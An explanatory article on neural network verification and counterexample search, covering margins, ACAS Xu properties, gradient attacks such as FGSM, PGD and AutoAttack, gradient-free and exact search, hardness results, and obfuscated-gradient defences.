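# Searching for counterexamples to neural network properties, in training and in verification

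## What does it mean to say that a neural network has a property?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the output a score for each label the photograph could receive. Engineers choose a general form for the function, with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes these weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The engineers then run the network on new examples and report its accuracy, such as 97% labeled correctly.

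A property of a neural network is a claim about every input of some kind, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas accuracy is measured only on the examples somebody happened to collect. Two examples of properties are "no change of at most this size to this photograph alters its label" and "this controller never tells an aircraft to hold its course when another aircraft is close ahead". A single exception makes such a claim false. Neural network verification tries to settle these claims, either by finding an exception or by proving that there is none. Image classifiers supplied much of the early motivation, because very accurate ones turned out to switch labels after changes too slight for a person to notice.

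### Region, margin and counterexample

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, a collection of test problems for verification tools, write a property in a form that covers nearly every case in the literature:

for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

Here C is the input region, the set of inputs that the property covers. The function h is the margin, a number computed from the network's output at x. Whoever states the property chooses h so that it is above zero exactly when the output is acceptable. A counterexample is an input in C whose margin is zero or below. The input in C with the lowest margin is the worst violation, or the closest the network comes to one if that margin is positive. A margin carries more information than a pass or a fail, since 0.01 and 5 both pass but 0.01 only barely. A search can use this difference to measure whether it is getting closer to a counterexample.

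Whether a value of exactly zero counts as satisfying the property is a matter of convention. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, count it as a pass, while Zhou and colleagues' formula counts it as a failure. Because computers round, two programs that run the same network on the same input can also produce values on opposite sides of zero. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the rules of the field's annual competition handle this. A counterexample must lie inside the region, with no tolerance, but its output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A tool that finds such a near miss earns full points, but the near miss does not count as evidence against a rival tool that reported a proof.

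Take the image classifier first. Let x₀ be a photograph with the correct label y, and let ε be a small number. The region C contains every image in which no pixel value differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε. If f_i(x) is the network's score for label i, the margin is

h(x) = the lowest value of f_y(x) − f_i(x) over all wrong labels i.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the scores are 6.0 for "cat", 5.2 for "dog" and 1.1 for "truck", so the margin is 0.8. If some permitted change moves "cat" to 5.7 and "dog" to 5.9, the margin is −0.2 and the altered image is a counterexample. Some of the 2026 competition problems set ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The images in those problems have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so C is a box in 3,072 dimensions and the network has to be right everywhere in it. The property is also local, which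 means that a proof for this photograph does not carry over to another one.

The aircraft case has far fewer inputs and a more interesting condition on the output. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table from sensor readings to advice, but it took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small prototype networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks became a standard test case after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) published ten properties for them. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five options, "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and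 the option with the lowest score is the advice.

Katz and colleagues' third property covers a head-on encounter. The region is a box again, this time with physical units:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away;
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from one's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly a half turn;
- the aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

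At those speeds the gap closes in less than a second. The property is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the margin is

h(x) = (score of "clear of conflict") − (lowest of the other four scores).

This margin is above zero exactly when some other advice wins. The cat label has to beat every rival, so its margin is the smallest of the comparisons. For the aircraft, any one of four turns is enough, so the margin is the largest of the comparisons. This pattern recurs across the field. An "and" in the property becomes a minimum, and an "or" becomes a maximum.

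The "or" is deliberate. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, observe that people who specify controllers usually want to rule out the unsafe actions and leave the rest open. This makes the property weak. A network can satisfy it by advising a gentle left where only a hard right would help. Katz and colleagues left to later work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids the collision, which depends on how the aircraft flies as well as on the network.

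A counterexample also doesn't always mean that the network is at fault. It proves that the network violates the stated property, and a person then has to decide which of the two to change. Another of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks but report that the behaviour was acceptable, as the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. For a different property, a counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

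### Two small networks, and the trouble with averages

It helps to have a case small enough to work out by hand. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let T be a tent: T(u) = max(0, 1 − |u|), which rises from 0 at u = −1 to 1 at u = 0 and falls back to 0 at u = 1. A ReLU, the commonest building block of modern networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and three of them make a tent:

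T(u) = ReLU(u + 1) − 2 ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − 1).

Now define

h(x) = 1 − 0.8 T((x + 0.5)/0.4) − c T((x − 0.7)/0.05).

This network has six ReLUs, and its output is its margin. Its graph is a flat line at height 1 with two dents. The wide dent runs from −0.9 to −0.1 and goes down to 0.2. The narrow one runs from 0.65 to 0.75 and goes down to 1 − c, where c is 1.2 in network A and 0.9 in network B.

| | Network A | Network B |
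|---|---|---|
| Average margin on [−1, 1] | 0.81 | 0.8175 |
| Lowest margin | −0.2, at x = 0.7 | 0.1, at x = 0.7 |
| Share of inputs that fail | 1/120 | none |
| Does the property hold? | no | yes |

The mean margins of networks A and B differ by less than 1%, and A gives an acceptable output on more than 99% of its inputs. But the property holds for B and fails for A, because it depends on the lowest margin, and the margin can drop far over a narrow range of inputs without changing the mean much.

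Ordinary training works on the average. It lowers a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, averaged over the training examples. Flinkow and colleagues set the worst-case alternative beside it:

average error: the mean of L(x, y) over the examples (x, y);

worst-case error: the mean, over the same examples, of the highest L(x′, y) for any x′ in the region around x.

The second quantity is still partly an average, since it takes the worst point within each region and then the mean across regions. A network can therefore score well on it and still fail badly around a few photographs. A property of one region depends only on the worst point in that region.

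### Refuted, proved or undecided

The property holds exactly when the lowest margin anywhere in C, which we call m, is above zero. Verification therefore means determining whether m is above zero, and Boetius and colleagues define it as the problem of minimising the margin over C. We can read m off the graph for A and B, but nobody can draw the graph for a network with 3,072 inputs, so we have to bound m from above and below.

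Trying an input traps it from above. Since m is the lowest margin in the region, the margin at any input x′ is at or above m. Let U be the lowest margin that anyone has found so far. A proof traps m from below, with an argument that covers the whole region at once and yields a number L that no margin in the region can undercut. So

L ≤ m ≤ U,

and there are three possible situations:

- If U ≤ 0, then m ≤ 0. The property is false, and the input that gave U is the counterexample: refuted.
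- If L > 0, then m > 0. The property is true for every input in C, tried or untried: proved.
- If L ≤ 0 < U, then m could lie on either side of zero: undecided.

The combination L > 0 and U ≤ 0 is impossible, and a tool that reports it has a bug.

Testing A and B at x = −0.5, the bottom of the wide dent, gives U = 0.2 for both. No tent rises above 1, so h cannot fall below 1 − 0.8 − c, which gives a quick lower bound of L = −1 for A and L = −0.7 for B. These bounds are correct, but they leave both networks undecided, even though B has the property and A lacks it. Testing x = 0.7 settles A by giving a counterexample. Testing more inputs cannot settle B, because every input passes and U never drops below 0.1. Proving that B has the property requires a sharper L, which methods that combine bounds with search can provide.

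A falsifier is a tool that only searches for counterexamples, so it can refute a property but never prove one. In the literature on image classifiers, this search is called an attack. A verifier also attempts a proof. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Katz and colleagues showed that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in all cases.

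Their results include all three outcomes. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they checked it. They left out three networks for encounters in which the two aircraft are a minute or more from losing vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" is then reasonable advice. The 35 refutations were of the property about distant intruders. Another property concerns the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. They proved it for 41 networks, which took more than four and a half days of computing in total, and could not decide it for the other four.

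Nine years later these questions are easy. The 2026 competition posed 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each, and Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled them all, proving 139 and refuting 47. Image classifiers are harder. On 200 questions about two mid-sized networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best tool proved 127 and refuted 33, leaving 40 undecided after 100 seconds each. The third-best tool left 63 undecided. These figures overstate the difficulty of a typical photograph, because the proposers had already removed those for which a basic method could prove the property. Each network either has the property or lacks it, so an undecided result reflects the limits of the tool and the time allowed.

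### What random tests can establish

The obvious way to look for a counterexample is to draw inputs at random, and this works tolerably on network A. The margin is zero or below where 1.2 T ≥ 1, which is within 1/120 of x = 0.7. That stretch has length 1/60 in an interval of length 2, so a random input fails with probability 1/120. The chance that n random inputs all miss the stretch is (119/120)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 358 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

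Now suppose the tester makes 358 draws on network B and sees no failures. The tester can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that fewer than one input in 120 fails. More draws make that fraction smaller but never zero. The test limits how often the network fails under one way of drawing inputs, but it doesn't establish the property, which covers all inputs.

Random testing quickly becomes less likely to find a failure as the number of input coordinates grows. Suppose the input has d coordinates and the network fails only when every one of them falls in a bad range covering 1/120 of its interval. The failing fraction of inputs is then (1/120)ᵈ. For two coordinates that is one input in 14,400. For three it is one in 1.7 million, and the tester needs about 5.2 million draws for the same 95% chance of finding a failure. For five, the number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network, it is one in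 25 billion. This is an unfavourable case, since real failures often leave some coordinates free to vary. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove the networks free of faults. An encounter is a richer test than a single random input, but 1.5 million random inputs would miss the three-coordinate failure about 42% of the time.

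Rare failures of this sort occur in trained systems. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) found that, for agents trained to drive or to control a humanoid body in simulation, reliably finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than all of training. It instead trained a second model to estimate, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail, and used those estimates to guide the tests. This method found failures with 198 times fewer trials in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. A tester who can also see the network's weights has a more direct guide, the slope of the margin.

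## How does one search for the worst violation?

The gradient of the margin, ∇h(x), lists the margin's slope along each input coordinate, so it shows which small changes to the input will lower the margin. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Without it, a tester with an image of 3,072 numbers would have to change them one at a time and run the network after each change.

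### One step along the slope

The simplest search takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives it from a linear model. Suppose the margin is h(x) = w·x + b, where wᵢ is the slope for coordinate i, and each coordinate may change by at most ε. The worst violation then comes from lowering every coordinate with a positive slope by ε and raising every coordinate with a negative slope by ε.

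x′ = x₀ − ε sign(w)

h(x′) = h(x₀) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each coordinate contributes little, but there are many of them. With 3,072 coordinates, an ε of 1/255 and slopes of size 0.1, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 0.1 × 3,072/255, or about 1.2. That is enough to take the cat photograph's margin from 0.8 to −0.4. If the tester instead moves each coordinate up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel out. The margin then typically changes by about 0.02, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Random noise is therefore a very poor way to search in high dimensions, even when counterexamples are close by.

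A real network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that most networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work. They replaced w with the gradient at the starting input:

x′ = x₀ − ε sign(∇h(x₀)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The original version raises the training loss instead of lowering the margin, so it has a plus sign. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 leaves the digits readable, but one network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s, the margin is exactly linear, so the step finds the worst violation. It raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

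FGSM assumes that the slope at one point holds across the whole region. This assumption fails on network A from the previous section. The graph is flat at 0, the centre of the region from −1 to 1, so the gradient there is zero and the search does not move. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as built for speed and notes that several smaller steps give better results.

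### Many steps

With many small steps, the search can recompute the slope after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like this:

1. Pick a random input in the region C.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the margin.
3. If the new input lies outside C, replace it with the nearest input inside C. This is the projection.
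4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the lowest margin found.
5. Start again from another random input.

With Π_C for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π_C(xₜ − α sign(∇h(xₜ))).

For images, the projection takes almost no computation because C is a box. If a pixel starts at 0.500 and ε is 8/255, its allowed range is about 0.469 to 0.531, and the projection changes a value of 0.540 to 0.531.

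The step size α can determine whether the search finds a counterexample. Suppose a search on network A starts at x = 0.66, on the left side of the narrow dent, with α = 0.01. The margin goes from 0.76 to 0.52, 0.28, 0.04 and then −0.20, so the search finds the counterexample at 0.7 in four steps. With α = 0.1, the first step lands at 0.76, beyond the dent, where the graph is flat again and the search gets stuck.

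Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few steps, so a large number of steps is little evidence of a strong search. Their variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts α during the search, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with α = 2ε, the full width of the box, to search widely at first. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves α if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check brought an improvement, or if α was not halved at the last check and the best value has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best input found so far.

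### How many starts are enough?

On network A, the starting point decides everything. With small steps there are three cases:

- 55% of starts land on a flat part of the graph and never move.
- 40% land in the wide dent, slide to x = −0.5 and stop there with a margin of 0.2.
- 5% land in the narrow dent, between 0.65 and 0.75, and reach the counterexample.

So one start succeeds with probability 1/20, and at least one of k independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − (19/20)ᵏ. This probability is 0.64 for 20 starts and 0.95 for 59.

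Random testing needed 358 draws for the same 95%. The gradient helps because a start only has to land in the dent, which is six times as wide as the stretch that fails. In one dimension this saves little computation, since each start takes several steps and each step takes more computation than a simple test. But with more inputs, the factor of six applies to each one. Suppose a network fails only when all five of its inputs are in a bad range, and following the gradient leads there from a range six times as wide for each input. Then one start in 3.2 million succeeds, compared with one random draw in 25 billion.

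Networks A and B have the same graph outside the narrow dent. A search that never enters the dent gets the same margins and slopes from both, so it cannot show which of the two has the property. A search with 20 starts has a 36% chance of never entering the dent.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such narrow dents in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no search that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. By the same arithmetic, if 3 starts in 100,000 led to a much worse violation, 100,000 starts would have found it with 95% probability. The search could easily have missed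 a violation reached from a much smaller share of starts, and Mądry and colleagues say they cannot rule out such isolated points.

### What should the search lower?

The search described so far lowers the margin. Much of the early work, including FGSM and PGD as first published, instead raised the cross-entropy loss, because training already uses it. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Each label's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and the probabilities add up to 1.

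The trouble comes when the network is very confident. Croce and Hein write out the gradient of the loss, in which z_y is the score of the correct label and z_i the score of a wrong one:

∇loss = (p − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all wrong labels i.

If p is close to 1, every term is close to zero. The cat photograph had scores of 6.0, 5.2 and 1.1, which give "cat" a probability of 0.69, and here the loss works well. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every photograph's label unchanged, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of "dog" falls to about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and PGD cannot move. The margin, by contrast, grows from 0.8 to 800, and its slopes keep the same signs.

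A poorly chosen loss can make a network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein tested a network by Atzmon and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labeled 81.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. After Auto-PGD altered the photographs using the cross-entropy loss, accuracy was still 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. With a margin-based loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 41.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the search was enough to make cross-entropy work much better.

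A network's robust accuracy under a search is the percentage of photographs that it labels correctly and for which the search finds no counterexample, so a stronger search gives a lower figure. Croce and Hein compared losses and step rules on 43 networks. With cross-entropy as the loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and Auto-PGD gave 54.0%. With the margin as the loss, they gave 50.4% and 49.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy more than improving the step size did.

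The sign of the margin also shows whether the search has succeeded. For this reason, *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) uses the margin as the search objective in its verifier, Charon. But the margin still depends on the scale of the scores, and extreme scaling can cause rounding problems here too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph this gives 0.8/4.9, or 0.16, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it. They call the negative of this ratio the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being another word for the scores. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reached 48.5%. On networks with a random component, however, cross-entropy gave the best results of the losses they tried.

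For a classifier, the margin h is the smallest of several comparisons, one for each wrong label. Its lowest value in the region is therefore the smallest of the lowest values of the separate comparisons. So the search can take one wrong label at a time and lower only that comparison, without switching between labels partway. Croce and Hein call this a targeted attack. It lowered the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 48.4% to 35.9%. The collision-avoidance property cannot be split up this way, because its margin is the largest of four comparisons, and a counterexample has to bring all four to zero or below at the same input.

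### AutoAttack

A tester who has to choose a loss, a step size and a number of starts can choose badly. Croce and Hein therefore combined four searches with fixed settings into a suite called AutoAttack, which counts an image as a failure of the network if any of the four finds a counterexample:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps. It is cheap, and works well on networks whose confidence is moderate.
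- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. It copes with very confident networks.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the lowest margin within a fixed distance. It also uses gradients, but is less sensitive to their size.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients at all, so it still works where they are zero or misleading.

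Four of the networks they tested show what this variety adds. Mądry and colleagues trained two of them, Atzmon and colleagues trained one, and Xiao and colleagues trained the other. The figures are the percentages of images on which each network withstood attack.

| Network | Unaltered images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
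| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The three gradient searches gave nearly the same result on the first network. On Xiao's network, FAB found no counterexamples, and the search without gradients did best. Across all 49 networks without a random component, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four searches, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best. The cross-entropy version was as much as 89 points behind.

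AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its fixed settings and variety of attacks. Some researchers trim it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, which posed no threat to the networks studied, and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard RobustBench. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists newer tools, including AttackBench, which compares implementations of attacks, and Minimum-Margin Attack, which is meant to give equally reliable results with much less computation.

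### Properties that are not about labels

Attack software was written for classifiers and checks only whether the label changes. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a way to use it for other properties without altering the attacks. Its example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. DroNet takes a greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. The property is that the steering angle is between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the probability of collision is at most 0.1.

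The first step is to write down what a violation looks like. The probability p must be at most 0.1, and the angle s must be either below −5 or above 5. The "or" gives two cases, and each becomes a search problem of its own. Take the second case, which consists of two conditions, p ≤ 0.1 and s > 5. Shriver and colleagues add a small layer to the end of the network with one ReLU per condition, which outputs zero when the condition is met and otherwise the amount by which it is missed. The sum is

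S = ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − s).

A tiny adjustment to the 5 handles the strict inequality. The enlarged network has two outputs, S and a constant 0, which serve as the scores for the labels "no violation" and "violation". For an image with p = 0.3 and s = 7, S is 0.2, so the label is "no violation". If an attack changes the label, it has brought S down to zero, and the altered image violates the original property. Another layer, added at the front, rescales each input to the range 0 to 1, as attack software requires.

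The construction can handle conditions that link inputs to outputs. It also works for claims that two networks agree, since one can join the two into a single network. But S cannot identify the worst violation, because it is zero for every counterexample. The larger of p − 0.1 and 5 − s can rank counterexamples, because it keeps falling after both conditions are met.

Shriver and colleagues then ran standard attacks on properties that no attack could previously handle. On 100 questions about two networks for self-driving cars, the verifiers of the time found 33 violations in an hour each. The attacks together found 82, including all 33. FGSM alone found 69, PGD found 73, and a closely related method that takes many small steps without a random start found 74. On ten properties of DroNet, which has more than 475,000 neurons, the verifiers could not run, and PGD found ten violations. A tool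 that tries random changes did best of the falsifiers on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but it found nothing on the driving networks, which have 30,000.

Tools in the annual verification competition now read general properties directly from a standard file format. Ladner and colleagues list one 2026 entrant that still uses the same idea, Shriver's own Agate, which merges all the cases into a single network.

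### Searching without a gradient

Sometimes the search has no gradient to follow. The network may be available only as a service that returns its outputs, its gradient may be zero, or its input may come from a program with discrete choices in it. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, study the last case. They write programs that turn a list of 13 to 69 numbers into a rendered scene and its correct answer. The numbers control properties such as the lighting, the shape of a chair or the pose of a person, and some of them switch between distinct options. The region C is the set of all such lists, and the search looks for the scene on which a vision network's error is largest.

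They compare several methods that need only the network's error on each scene:

- CMA-ES draws a few hundred candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, shifts the cloud towards the best of them, and adjusts its width and direction. Over many rounds the cloud moves to a bad region and narrows.
- DIRECT divides the region into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps dividing boxes that are large or have a promising centre. It involves no chance. On network A it tests 0, then −2/3 and 2/3, and the last of these happens to lie in the narrow dent.
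- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next inputs. Nugent and Deng use a version called TuRBO, which searches near the best point and starts afresh when it stops improving.
- Differential evolution and genetic algorithms keep a population of inputs and combine them to make new ones.

Each method had a million tries per network. One task was to estimate which way each point of a curved surface faces. For networks trained in the ordinary way, the worst error found averaged 8.2 degrees with random sampling and 43.4 degrees with CMA-ES. Nugent and Deng then pooled the scenes from all searches and checked which method had found the worst one for each of 100 networks. CMA-ES had found it for 45 networks, differential evolution for 23, TuRBO for 17, the genetic algorithm for 15, and DIRECT and random sampling for none. But the ranking depended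 on the task. CMA-ES ranked first 24 times out of 25 on the scenes with 69 parameters, but never on human poses, where TuRBO did best.

For a quick check, Nugent and Deng recommend CMA-ES, differential evolution and the genetic algorithm. These three came within 5% of the full result on 87 of the 100 networks. Bayesian optimisation makes most sense when each test is slow, such as a long simulation, because choosing the next input also takes time. DIRECT suits problems with only a few inputs, because the number of boxes grows quickly with each added input.

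When a network has few inputs, one can also space the starting points evenly and then refine the best of them. On network A, 21 evenly spaced starts are less than 0.1 apart, so at least one must fall in the narrow dent and the search is certain to succeed, whereas 20 random starts succeed with probability 0.64. With five inputs, a grid this fine would need 21⁵ points, about 4 million, and a narrower dent would require an even finer grid. Sobol sequences are lists of points that cover a region more evenly than random ones, without a grid's fixed number of points. SobolBox, one of the falsifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, tests such points first, then refines the most promising areas with a swarm of moving candidates and a local search. It doesn't need access to the network's weights.

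Nugent and Deng prove that random sampling, DIRECT and TuRBO eventually find the worst case, under mild conditions on the scenes. They also prove that there is no limit to how long this can take, so a search that has stopped improving may still be far from the worst case.

### Exact search

For a small ReLU network, one can find the worst violation with certainty. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Network A has six ReLUs, each of which puts one corner in the graph, at −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. Between corners the graph is a straight line, which is lowest at one of its ends, so one only needs to compute the margin at the six corners and at the ends of the region, −1 and 1. The lowest of the eight values is −0.2 for network A, which therefore violates the property, and 0.1 for network B, which therefore satisfies it throughout the region.

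Larger networks have too many pieces to list by hand, and mixed-integer programming organises the work. A mixed-integer program minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and some of its variables may only be 0 or 1. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which is 0 or 1, records which side of zero the ReLU is on:

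y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. One writes these four conditions for every ReLU, adds the limits of the region C, and uses a solver to find the lowest margin. Once every a has a value, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solvers can use branch and bound to rule out most of these without trying them, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially.

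Better software is unlikely to remove this growth entirely, because the problem is NP-hard. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", where a and b are each true (1) or false (0), and define for a and b between 0 and 1

h(a, b) = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + min(a, 1 − a) + min(b, 1 − b).

The first term is zero when "a or b" is true, and the second when "not a or b" is true. The last two are zero only when a and b are exactly 0 or 1. ReLUs can compute these two as well, since min(a, 1 − a) = a − ReLU(2a − 1). No term is negative, so the margin is zero exactly when a and b solve the puzzle, for example at a = 0 and b = 1, and a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The same construction works for any number of variables. A search that was always fast and never missed a counterexample would therefore solve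 all such puzzles fast, and most computer scientists believe no method can.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that several hoped-for ways around this also fail. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n ReLUs each has up to about n to the power of (ℓ − 1)d linear pieces, and the obvious method is to check them all. They prove that no method does substantially better in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles. The problem remains hard with very few inputs if the network may have many layers. Even approximating a network's highest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the problem also remains hard after small random changes to the weights, so the difficulty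 is not confined to a few carefully constructed networks.

These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, delays the doubling by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, it treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate quantities, starts with values that may contradict each other, and repairs one contradiction at a time. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier solvers could. But it stops at the first counterexample it finds, which may not be the worst one.

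Most later verifiers do the same. When Boetius and colleagues needed the worst violation, they had to modify an existing verifier to find it. In their tests on an MNIST network, PGD was about ten times faster than a verifier set to stop at the first counterexample, and sometimes found a worse violation. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

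## Why can a search that finds nothing mislead?

On a small network, an exact solver can check the result of a failed PGD search. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a handwritten 8 whose pixels could each change by up to 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst image from this search as an 8. A mixed-integer solver then found an image within the same pixel limits that the network classified as a 2.

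Gowal and colleagues also ran both PGD and the solver on all 10,000 digits of the MNIST test set, using a network they had trained to be easy to verify. With changes of up to 0.3, PGD produced errors on 6.12% of the digits, but the solver could not rule out an error on 8.05%. For each of the 193 digits that make up the difference, either PGD missed a counterexample or the solver ran out of time.

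Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true worst case and the worst case that a search finds the network's obscurity to that search. In terms of robust accuracy,

obscurity = (robust accuracy under the search) − (true robust accuracy).

Nobody can compute the share of photographs that a large network would still label correctly after a perfect search, but a stronger search shows the minimum by which a weaker one overestimated that share. If the weaker search leaves 75% of photographs correctly labeled and the stronger one leaves 10%, the weaker search overestimated the share by at least 65 percentage points. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps of this size since 2018.

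### Gradients that lead nowhere

A defence is a change to a network, its training or its input that is meant to remove counterexamples. Some defences leave the counterexamples in place and only make the gradient less useful for finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such gradients obfuscated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds Network A's input x to two decimal places. The margin becomes a step function of x, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, and PGD never moves from its starting point. The counterexample is still there, since every x between 0.695 and 0.705 rounds to 0.70, where the margin is −0.2. But a search now has to start inside that range to find it, so the chance that a single start succeeds falls from 1/20 to 1/200. With 20 starts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 64% to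 about 10%.

The remedy is to run the defended network unchanged but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The search then follows the original network's slope from x = 0.66 and reaches 0.70 in four steps, as before. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works whenever a smooth function approximates the step that breaks the gradient.

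"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested a defence by Buckman and colleagues that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers had built a search for such codes, and it left the network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The paper's own method, BPDA, treats each jump in the code as a gradual ramp, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. The designers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined their code with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the code gives about 50%. The combination did worse because the network had trained only on the counterexamples that the weaker search could find.

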